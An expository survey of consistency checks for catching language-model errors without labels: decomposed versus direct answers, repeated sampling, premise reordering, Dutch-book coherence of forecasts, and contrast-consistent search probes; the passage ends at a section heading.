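Repeated sampling varies the random choices a model makes while answering a question, whereas decomposition changes the steps it takes to reach the answer. This matters when a model takes a *shortcut*, such as naming a person it strongly associates with the words in the question. Suppose Llama answers "Eleanor Roosevelt" 99% of the time when asked the whole First Lady question. Ten samples would all agree on this wrong answer about 90% of the time. The sub-questions "Who was President at that date?" and "Who was Harry Truman's wife?" don't mention a First Lady and the war together, so the same association is less likely to mislead the model.

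Bottman and colleagues often saw this pattern when thinking models gave conflicting answers. In the *Gone with the Wind* question, for example, the direct answer was the star's famous co-star instead of a husband.

Repeated sampling has an advantage when a model is guessing. If the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, whether it answers directly or decomposes the task, one direct and one decomposed answer will match half the time. Ten repeated samples will all match only about 0.2% of the time, so they would almost always reveal the guess. The two methods could therefore catch different errors.

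The distinction is less clear when the model writes out its reasoning. The two correct chains for Henry's bike trip split the problem differently, so sampling varied the solution method as well as the random choices. But the model chooses the split in each chain and may choose the same one every time. With a fixed decomposition, the user makes sure the model answers each part.

### Twelve models on two-step questions

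In June 2026, Bottman and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 403 to 625 two-step questions from each of four datasets. People had written the decompositions. The models answered the HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions from memory and received a passage with each MuSiQue and DROP question.

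For each question, the team compared a short direct answer with the decomposed answer, which took three calls at temperature 0, a setting that removes nearly all the randomness. They scored the agreement from 0 to 1 and called this score *operadic consistency*. For the sampling score, they asked the whole question ten times at temperature 0.7, told the model to think step by step, and measured how often pairs of final answers agreed. They also sampled ten short direct answers without reasoning, and tested *P(True)*, the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

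The table shows how closely each model's average score tracked its accuracy across the twelve models.

| Score | Calls per question | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and decomposed answers agree | 3 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Ten step-by-step samples agree | 10 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Ten short samples agree | 10 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
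| Low semantic entropy | 10 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| P(True), nine models only | 1 | 0.02 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.21 |

Step-by-step sampling matched the decomposition check on two datasets and did much worse on the other two. Bottman and colleagues explain that a confidently wrong model answers as consistently as a confidently right one, so consistency is weak evidence of which model is better.

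Each correlation uses only twelve points. The 95% interval, by the usual formula, runs from about 0.80 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.94, and from about −0.19 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.43. The gap on MuSiQue is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The correlations also depend on the comparison rule. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the correlations for the decomposition check ranged from 0.69 on StrategyQA to 0.97 on HotpotQA.

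The correlations suggest a way to estimate a new model's accuracy without grading its answers. The team fitted a line to eleven models' agreement rates and accuracies and used it to predict the twelfth model's accuracy. The predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.6 for step-by-step sampling. The largest error was 13 points, on DROP. The method still needs labelled results for the other eleven models on the same questions.

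#### Which answers are wrong

To test whether the scores could identify individual wrong answers, Bottman and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 24,600 answers. The scores included operadic consistency, step-by-step sampling and semantic entropy. The regression estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with each score when the other scores stay the same.

All three scores contributed on every dataset. The coefficient for operadic consistency was 2.24 on MuSiQue, 1.69 on StrategyQA and 1.19 on DROP. Going from no agreement to full agreement therefore multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 9.4 (e^2.24), 5.4 and 3.3 respectively. On MuSiQue, for example, if a direct answer has a 30% chance of being right when the routes disagree, an answer with the same sampling scores has an 80% chance when the routes agree.

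The next table shows how well each score alone predicts whether an answer is correct, measured by McFadden's pseudo-R². The measure is 0 if the score predicts no better than the overall accuracy does and 1 if it predicts perfectly.

| Score used alone | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and decomposed answers agree | 0.179 | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0.089 |
| Ten step-by-step samples agree | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
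| Ten short samples agree | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.152 |
| Low semantic entropy | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.191 | 0.152 |

The decomposition check performed best on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It did about as well as short samples and semantic entropy on StrategyQA, and clearly worse than both on DROP. But it needed three calls, while those two methods needed ten.

Step-by-step sampling is at a disadvantage here because the answer being tested is the short direct one, which isn't among the samples. If a model's short answer is wrong but all ten reasoning chains reach the right answer, the sampling score is at its maximum even though the chains contradict the short answer. Counting how many samples match the short answer would be a better use of them, but the study doesn't report this score.

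Sampling short answers avoids the problem because the samples come from the same kind of prompt as the answer being tested. The semantic entropy results are so close to the short-sample results that the team probably calculated entropy from the short answers. If so, the regression already accounts for random variation in the direct answer, and the decomposition check still adds information beyond that.

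#### Gains from combining the scores

To see how useful this information is, the team combined operadic consistency with agreement among three step-by-step samples. They fitted the combination on eleven models and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for each model. Compared with the three samples alone, the combined score raised AUROC by 0.092 on HotpotQA, 0.117 on DROP, 0.153 on MuSiQue and 0.164 on StrategyQA. All four 95% intervals excluded zero.

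Bottman and colleagues describe this as an equal-cost comparison because each method takes three calls. But the combined score requires both methods and so takes six calls, compared with four for sampling if one includes the call that produces the direct answer. The two extra calls are short, limited to 64 tokens of output each, compared with 512 for each reasoning chain. Even so, the comparison doesn't show whether decomposition helps more than using the same amount of compute for extra samples. Adding the check to ten samples also improved the results on every dataset, though by less.

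The decomposition check also had help that sampling did not, because people had already worked out how to split each question.

#### Is the decomposed route just unstable?

A sceptic could argue that operadic consistency only measures what repeated sampling already measures. If a model's decomposed answers to hard questions change from run to run, they will often differ from the direct answer, and the disagreement will show only that the question is hard.

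To test whether instability explained the effect, Bottman and colleagues kept the model's first sub-answer fixed, sampled its answer to the second sub-question ten times, and added the agreement among these ten answers to the regression. If it did, operadic consistency should have lost much of its predictive power to this new score.

| Dataset | Coefficient for operadic consistency | Coefficient for stability of the second step |
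|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.01 | −0.49 |
| MuSiQue | 2.28 | −0.26 |
| StrategyQA | 1.87 | −0.70 |
| DROP | 1.23 | −0.24 |

The coefficients for operadic consistency remained large. The stability coefficients were all negative, and only those for HotpotQA and StrategyQA were statistically significant. Instability in the second step therefore doesn't explain the result.

The test leaves out the first step, where a model may also be unstable. One MuSiQue question asks how many people can play the game based on the show that includes "Steven the Sword Fighter". Asked which show this was, Llama 3.3 70B replied "Sixteenth episode", and its decomposed answer was then "No multiplayer". Its direct answer was "Four characters", and the correct answer is seven. The check flagged a wrong answer, but the disagreement came at least partly from a mistake in the first step. Resampling both steps would show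 how often such mistakes vary from run to run.

The team also tested whether a *process reward model*, a separate model trained to score each reasoning step, could replace the comparison. Scores from one such model, Skywork, added information on StrategyQA and DROP, but the coefficient for operadic consistency stayed at or above 1.11 on every dataset. Skywork's training focused on maths and code, so a reward model trained on factual questions might do better.

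### Thinking models

Repeated sampling did better than decomposition on five thinking models: DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.1, Cogito v2.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. Bottman and colleagues gave each model 100 questions from each of four datasets, with GSM8K replacing HotpotQA, and took the decompositions from the models' own reasoning. After removing unusable cases, they had 1,878 answers.

Agreement among three samples had a pseudo-R² of 0.174, compared with 0.128 for operadic consistency. Using both raised the pseudo-R² to 0.226. Their correlation was only 0.39, so each contained information that the other lacked. Semantic entropy added little, because with ten samples its correlation with sample agreement was 0.97.

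The reversal may have several causes. A thinking model works through steps even when it receives the whole question, so decomposition changes its reasoning less. The check also reuses the first sub-answer from the original reasoning, so it can miss early mistakes. Finally, the sampled answers come from the same kind of reasoning as the answer being tested, so sampling no longer has the disadvantage it had with the other twelve models.

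The table shows how much AUROC rose when the team added the decomposition check to sampling, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Dataset | Added to three samples | Added to ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.052 (0.022 to 0.085) | 0.023 (0.019 to 0.028) |
| StrategyQA | 0.050 (0.028 to 0.072) | 0.012 (−0.008 to 0.032) |
| GSM8K | 0.134 (0.071 to 0.180) | 0.054 (0.005 to 0.108) |
| DROP | 0.071 (0.023 to 0.129) | 0.035 (−0.006 to 0.078) |

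The team made the same eight comparisons with AUARC. Across both metrics, all 16 estimates were positive, and 12 of the intervals excluded zero. The other four were for StrategyQA and DROP with ten samples. With enough sampling, then, the extra benefit of decomposition becomes small and sometimes uncertain.

The intervals also look more conclusive than they are. The team calculated them by resampling the gains of only five models. If all five gains are positive, an interval calculated this way can't include zero. But if each gain were independently as likely to be negative as positive, all five would still be positive one time in 32. The 16 comparisons also aren't independent, because they reuse the same models and many of the same answers.

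### Longer questions and stronger models

Bottman and colleagues tested only two-step questions and left out the largest commercial models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some of these models gave wordy answers that would have required changes to the scoring. Madhwal and colleagues used longer decompositions and included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helps fill both gaps.

The repeated-sampling method collected seven direct answers to each question and rejected the result unless at least four agreed. This rule caught only 5% to 18% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Disagreement between the direct and assistive answers caught 32% to 63%. But the four-of-seven threshold is lenient, because a model guessing between two answers can easily meet it.

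Madhwal and colleagues therefore also used the number of matching answers as a score and chose the best cut-off afterwards, which was always six or seven out of seven. The results below are averages over Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue.

| Model | AUROC, seven samples | AUROC, decomposition | F1, seven samples | F1, decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
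| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Decomposition had the higher AUROC for three of the four models, even though it gives only a yes-or-no verdict while sampling gives a graded score. The differences were small except for Llama. The samples came from the same direct prompt as the answer being tested, so this comparison is fairer to sampling than the one with the twelve models.

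Sampling performed better only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers. This fits the results for the five thinking models, though one more model is weak evidence for a general pattern. Madhwal and colleagues didn't report the graded comparison for GPT-5.1.

Sampling and the assistive version used similar numbers of tokens, 6.5 and 5.6 times as many as a direct answer, but sampling made the model write about 60% more text.

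## Changing the order of premises and of probability questions

A tester can also create a second route to the answer by reordering the information in the question instead of splitting it into sub-questions. The tester can usually see easily that the new order should not change the answer.

### Reordering the facts in a question

Suppose a maths problem says that Tom picks 30 apples, gives 6 to his sister and divides the rest equally among four boxes. Another version describes the boxes first and mentions the 30 apples last, but each box still holds six apples. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Xinyun Chen et al., 2024) introduced R-GSM, a benchmark of 220 such pairs. GPT-4-turbo solved 94% of the original problems but only 85% of the reordered ones. On logic problems, shuffling the premises could lower accuracy by more than 30%.

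The original order of the premises isn't always the best one. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing them made most of the tested models less likely to commit certain fallacies, as it often does in people.

Order can also have little effect on average. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, gave models MuSiQue questions with up to 20 documents, two to four of which held the necessary facts. They placed those documents in the order of the reasoning steps or in reverse. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models without further training changed by at most about two percentage points.

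Average accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models facts such as "James is in front of Andrew" about a line of 4 to 1,024 people, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. A second version shuffled the facts and reworded some of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini got 70% of the original versions and 72% of the second versions right, but on 33% of the pairs it got exactly one version right.

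Most of the effect on accuracy came from the rewording. Shuffling alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, whereas rewording every fact lowered it by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

Stronger models still change some answers when only the order changes. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (May 2026), Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli tested 18 models that accept text and images. They asked each question in six orders and counted it as flipped if any answer differed. When they reordered passages of evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 13% of questions, ChatGPT 5.5 on 23%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 24% and the smallest Qwen model on 72%. They compared short answers as text, so some of these flips may be differences in wording.

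A model may also change its answer when the order stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions for three closed models. For two of them, two calls with different orders disagreed about as often as two calls with the same order. Paruchuri and colleagues ran a same-order control on two Gemini models and found that reordering changed answers substantially more often than repetition did. Without such a control, a tester can't tell order sensitivity from the random variation that repeated sampling already measures.

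### Whether a changed answer is a wrong one

Jiang and Zhai's results also show how well the comparison identifies wrong answers. The table pools all line lengths, and its last two columns follow from their figures for accuracy, agreement and pairs in which both answers are right.

| Model | Original answer right | Two answers agree | Right when they agree | Original right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
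| GPT-5 | 94% | 86% | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 88% | 97% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 72% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76% | 73% | 83% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 67% | 81% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 57% | 58% | 52% |

For every model, an answer that stayed the same after the order changed was more likely to be right. But discarding GPT-5's original answer at each disagreement would remove nearly three right answers for every wrong one. For Qwen3.5-9B, agreement was almost useless as a sign that an answer was right.

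Part of the signal comes from line length, since longer lines are harder. As a yes-or-no error detector for GPT-4.1, the comparison has an AUROC of about 0.78 over all lengths but only about 0.63 among lines of 1,024 people. It is better at identifying hard questions than at identifying wrong answers among equally hard questions.

The rate of agreement can also be misleading. In a second task, Jiang and Zhai gave models a set of if-then rules and asked whether a conclusion followed. One version of each rule had the form "If a and b, then c", and the other put c first. With 4 rules, GPT-4.1's two answers agreed 92% of the time, and 98% of the shared answers were right. With 128 rules, the two answers still agreed 88% of the time, but only half of the shared answers were right, which is no better than guessing on a yes/no question.

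More reasoning can make a model's two answers agree less often but make agreement a better sign that they are correct. On lines of 2,048 people, GPT-5.4's two answers agreed 83% of the time at low reasoning effort and 67% at high effort, but when they agreed, they were right about 61% of the time at low effort and 94% at high effort. On shorter lines, high effort removed nearly all the disagreement and nearly all the errors. Reasoning doesn't always help. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model changed its answer on 55% of questions when the options changed position, and on 53% when it reasoned first.

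A model's confidence partly predicts whether reordering will change its answer. *Maya a1* (2026) sorted 951 multiple-choice questions by how confident the base model was. Reordering the options changed its answer on 54% of the least confident third and 8% of the most confident third. But Paruchuri and colleagues found that stated confidence understated the risk that the answer would change by 9 to 62 percentage points, so it doesn't replace the reordering test.

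Voting across different orders rarely corrects the answers. In *Maya a1*, a vote over about four orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, because the model made mostly the same mistakes in every order. Huang and colleagues did better by using the model's *attention*, the weights that show how strongly it draws on each part of its input. They sampled answers under different document orders and kept the one with the highest peak in attention to a single document. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%, so at least some of the reordered prompts had produced right answers that the model missed with the original order.

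Models that handle reordering well can still represent the order internally. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) shuffled the rules in small function puzzles and compared the internal states of 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The more accurate models represented the different orders more distinctly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. After Tao adjusted for model size, the link became inconclusive on the hardest puzzles.

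### Two orders for one probability

With probabilities, changing the order gives an exact test. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 60% chance of winning the presidency, and a 50% chance of winning the Senate if it wins the presidency. Together these imply a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of winning both. The forecaster also gives the party a 40% chance of winning the Senate, and a 90% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the Senate. These imply a 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 chance of winning both. The two orders are equivalent routes to the same probability, because for any events A and B

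P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B).

A bettor can profit from the gap by trading tickets with the forecaster at the forecaster's own prices. Each ticket pays a fixed amount if an event happens. Some tickets are valid only under a condition, and the seller refunds the price if the condition fails. The bettor makes four trades:

1. Buy a ticket that pays $0.50 if the party wins the presidency, for $0.30.
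2. Buy a ticket that pays $1 if the party wins the Senate, valid only if it wins the presidency, for $0.50.
3. Sell a ticket that pays $0.90 if the party wins the Senate, for $0.36.
4. Sell a ticket that pays $1 if the party wins the presidency, valid only if it wins the Senate, for $0.90.

| The party wins | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Trade 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | +$0.20 | +$0.50 | −$0.54 | −$0.10 | +$0.06 |
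| only the presidency | +$0.20 | −$0.50 | +$0.36 | $0 | +$0.06 |
| only the Senate | −$0.30 | $0 | −$0.54 | +$0.90 | +$0.06 |
| neither | −$0.30 | $0 | +$0.36 | $0 | +$0.06 |

The first two trades buy a bet that pays $1 if the party wins both for $0.30, and the other two sell the same bet for $0.36. The bettor keeps the difference whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a *Dutch book*. Probabilities are *coherent* if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

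The gap doesn't show which of the four forecasts is wrong. Lowering 90% to 75% would make both products 0.30, and raising 50% to 60% would make both 0.36.

### Tests on forecasts, chess engines and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on this rule and three others. Under the other three, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, paraphrased questions must get the same probability, and predictions must not move in a direction that the quantity can't. For example, the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres can't get slower over time. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2.

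| Check | Number of cases | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-directional quantities | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Two orders for one probability | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved least on the last check, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing mistakes as models get better. But the scoring contributes to the difference. The two-order check's score is the square root of the gap between the products, so a gap above 0.04 counts as a strong violation. The example above scores √0.06 ≈ 0.24. For an event and its negation, a strong violation required the two probabilities to add up to a total more than 0.2 away from 1.

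Randomness explained little of the inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times without changing the wording, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they paraphrased it.

They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write the opposite question and answer both. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the two-order check. With so few cases, these increases could be due to chance, but the improvement evidently didn't carry over to the other rules.

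One rule for the chess engines was that, without pawns or castling, rotating the board shouldn't change a position's value. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the engine Leela's evaluations of rotated or mirrored boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Another rule was that playing the engine's recommended move should leave its evaluation roughly unchanged. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but gave Black a 0% chance after that move was played. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

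In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original criminal record but granted it when the record was worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When Fluri and colleagues paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed.

### Measuring incoherence by the bettor's profit

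At fixed prices, a bettor could make the profit from a Dutch book as large as they liked by raising the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore records only whether a Dutch book exists. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, which limits the profit. Their *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, the metric is

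−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 that should sum to 1 score 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.10 in total, but they score 0.057. The metric penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily because treating an unlikely event as almost impossible can be a serious mistake.

The same formula applies to decomposed probabilities. Suppose the forecaster's probabilities for the two steps multiply to 0.30, but it answers 0.36 when asked directly for the chance of both events. The metric is only 0.004, so these forecasts would pass. Under Fluri and colleagues' score, the same 0.06 gap between two products would be a strong violation, so failure rates from the two studies aren't comparable.

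Paleka and colleagues also used a *frequentist metric*, which measures how far the stated probabilities depart from coherence relative to the random error of a hypothetical forecaster. This forecaster simulates the future many times and reports how often an event occurs.

Of the original questions, 242 came from prediction platforms and 1,000 from news articles, and all were about events in mid-2024. GPT-4o combined them into related questions, and a model then rejected combinations that didn't have the intended logical form. Forecasters based on eight models answered each question separately. The table shows the correlation between the forecasters' average arbitrage metrics and their Brier scores, here calculated by comparing their probabilities with what happened. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to make larger errors.

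| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
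| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check applies compositional consistency to probabilities, since it compares a direct answer with the product of two steps. This check and its three-event version were the only ones with correlations of about 0.7 or more on both sets of questions. With the frequentist metric, their correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, so the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring incoherence.

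General ability explains part of the link. Models' error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also correlated with their forecasting errors, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The arbitrage metric over all ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly. The sample included only about a dozen forecasters, many of them the same model with different prompts, and the correlations compare whole forecasters, not individual forecasts from one model.

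Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, was often incoherent. On the platform questions, it failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional checks.

### Whether forcing coherence improves forecasts

A program can make incoherent forecasts coherent by replacing them with the prices the bettor would choose. If a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 for two wordings of the same question, both become 0.555. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that applies this correction to GPT-4o-mini. It generates a related question, asks the model both questions, and returns the corrected forecast for the original. It can also repeat the process on its own corrected forecasts.

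This made the forecasts more coherent on the rule used for the correction, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or more coherent on other rules.

The arithmetic helps explain the result. If the forecasts are 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, the correction changes them to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event then happens, the correction has made the first forecast worse and the second better, and the improvement is larger than the loss. The total logarithmic score, which the market uses, rises by 0.01 whether or not the event happens. But this gain is guaranteed only for the two forecasts together, and a user wants only one of them.

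Paleka and colleagues corrected forecasts using negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, but not the conditional check, which had tracked accuracy best. Their result therefore does not show whether reconciling a direct probability with a decomposed one would help.

Consistency can also rise while accuracy falls. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. When Jiang and Zhai disabled selected parts of Qwen3-8B, agreement between its answers to the two versions of a question rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy on the original version fell from 64.5% to 59%.

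### Dutch books against 2026 models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and asked 14 related questions about the next day, each in a separate session. They limited the bettor's total stake to one unit, instead of using moving prices, and calculated the largest profit the bettor could guarantee.

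In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would lie between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 38.33% that it would lie between 0 and 1. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% to the whole range from −1 to 1. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each of the smaller ranges and sells a third of a unit on the larger one makes 0.011 units whatever happens.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 units for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but coherence separated them more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score. Some models may have seen the actual returns during training, so their Brier scores are a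 less reliable measure of forecasting skill.

Repeated sampling would have missed most of this incoherence because GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts contradicted each other but rarely changed between runs. It gave the same probability in all five runs for 95% of questions, so averaging its answers across runs barely helped.

The incoherence almost disappeared when the team put all 14 questions in one prompt, where the model could make the numbers add up before answering. For this kind of check to work, the tester has to ask the questions separately, as Madhwal and colleagues did with sub-questions.

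Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made coherence worse. Such remarks, for example that the user felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also raised the profit, partly because a larger set of related questions gives the bettor more ways to win.

### Questions without agreed answers

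Caspar Oesterheld examined whether consistency could measure skill at philosophy, where researchers often disagree about the right answer but agree about which answers are consistent with each other. For example, evidential decision theory recommends taking only one box in *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle about a choice that somebody has already predicted. A model should therefore be at least as confident that taking one box is right as it is that the theory is right.

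The experiment used a simpler rule. Models rated critiques of arguments on conceptual topics, and Oesterheld compared the ratings of 398 critiques with those of slightly reworded versions. He sampled 20 to 40 ratings of each version and estimated the squared difference between the averages, correcting for random variation. He divided this by how much the model's ratings varied across the whole dataset, because a model that gives every critique nearly the same rating would otherwise look very consistent. He measured skill by how well a model's ratings ranked the critiques.

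| Comparison | Number compared | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, without one outlier | 32 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 nano with different prompts and temperatures | 116 | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with different prompts and temperatures | 105 | 0.03 |

Including the outlier lowers the first correlation to 0.19. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. The second row matters more for improving a model because it compares versions of one model, so it can't reflect differences in general ability between models. Its correlation is probably real but accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranking error. Selecting prompts for their consistency would therefore be a weak way to find better ones.

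### Reconciling and weighting human forecasts

Psychologists and statisticians faced the same problem with people. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1979), Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown proposed that an analyst treat incoherent estimates as imperfect measurements of a coherent set of probabilities, then combine them, giving more weight to those likely to have smaller errors.

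Combining the two estimates of the party's chance of winning both offices, 0.30 and 0.36, in this way gives 0.33 if they are equally reliable and their errors are independent. If the second estimate has half the error variance of the first, it gets twice the weight, which gives 0.34. The calculation requires a judgement about which order people find easier to estimate, and we can't infer that from the disagreement alone. Any bias that both estimates share will remain in the combined figure.

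In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Christopher Karvetski and three colleagues asked forecasters in 2013 for extra probabilities that were logically related to the main question. They adjusted each person's forecasts to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose original forecasts had been more coherent. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average of the forecasts.

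That gain is compatible with the disappointing results from correcting a single model. Karvetski and colleagues could give more weight to the more careful forecasters, but a program that corrects GPT-4o-mini has only that model's forecasts to use. Paleka and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar, also found their correlations by comparing forecasters, so their results support using coherence to choose or weight models more than using it to correct one model's answers.

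## Consistency checks on a model's internal states

A model's output can differ from what the model internally represents as true, for example when it repeats a common misconception from its training text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye et al. (2022) tried to find what a model represents as true by reading its internal states. No labels exist for this, so they used the logical rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Fluri et al. and Paleka et al. later applied the same rule to forecasts.

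### How contrast-consistent search works

The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input and leaves the model itself unchanged. It has five steps:

1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on each text and record its *hidden state* at the end, a long list of numbers from one layer of the network.
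3. Normalise the hidden states by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this step, the clearest difference between the two texts would be their last word.
4. Train the probe to turn each hidden state into a probability that the text is true. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it to a value between 0 and 1.
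5. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Both are necessary, because a probe that gave 0.5 to every text would make the first term zero, and a probe that gave 0 to every text would make the second term zero.

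| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

The first pair is consistent and confident, and the probe answers "yes" with a probability of 0.955. The second pair is consistent but undecided, and the third accepts both answers. The last pair has the same loss as the first but gives the opposite answer. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the more accurate one, which requires an answer key. They also describe a method that needs no key. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is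 the false one.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) resembles the decomposition check in that both use a logical rule instead of labels. The decomposition check applies its rule to the model's existing answers, and a violation proves an error. CCS instead trains a probe to satisfy its rule. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the probe's answers are right, just as agreement between decompositions doesn't prove that the shared answer is right.

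### The original results

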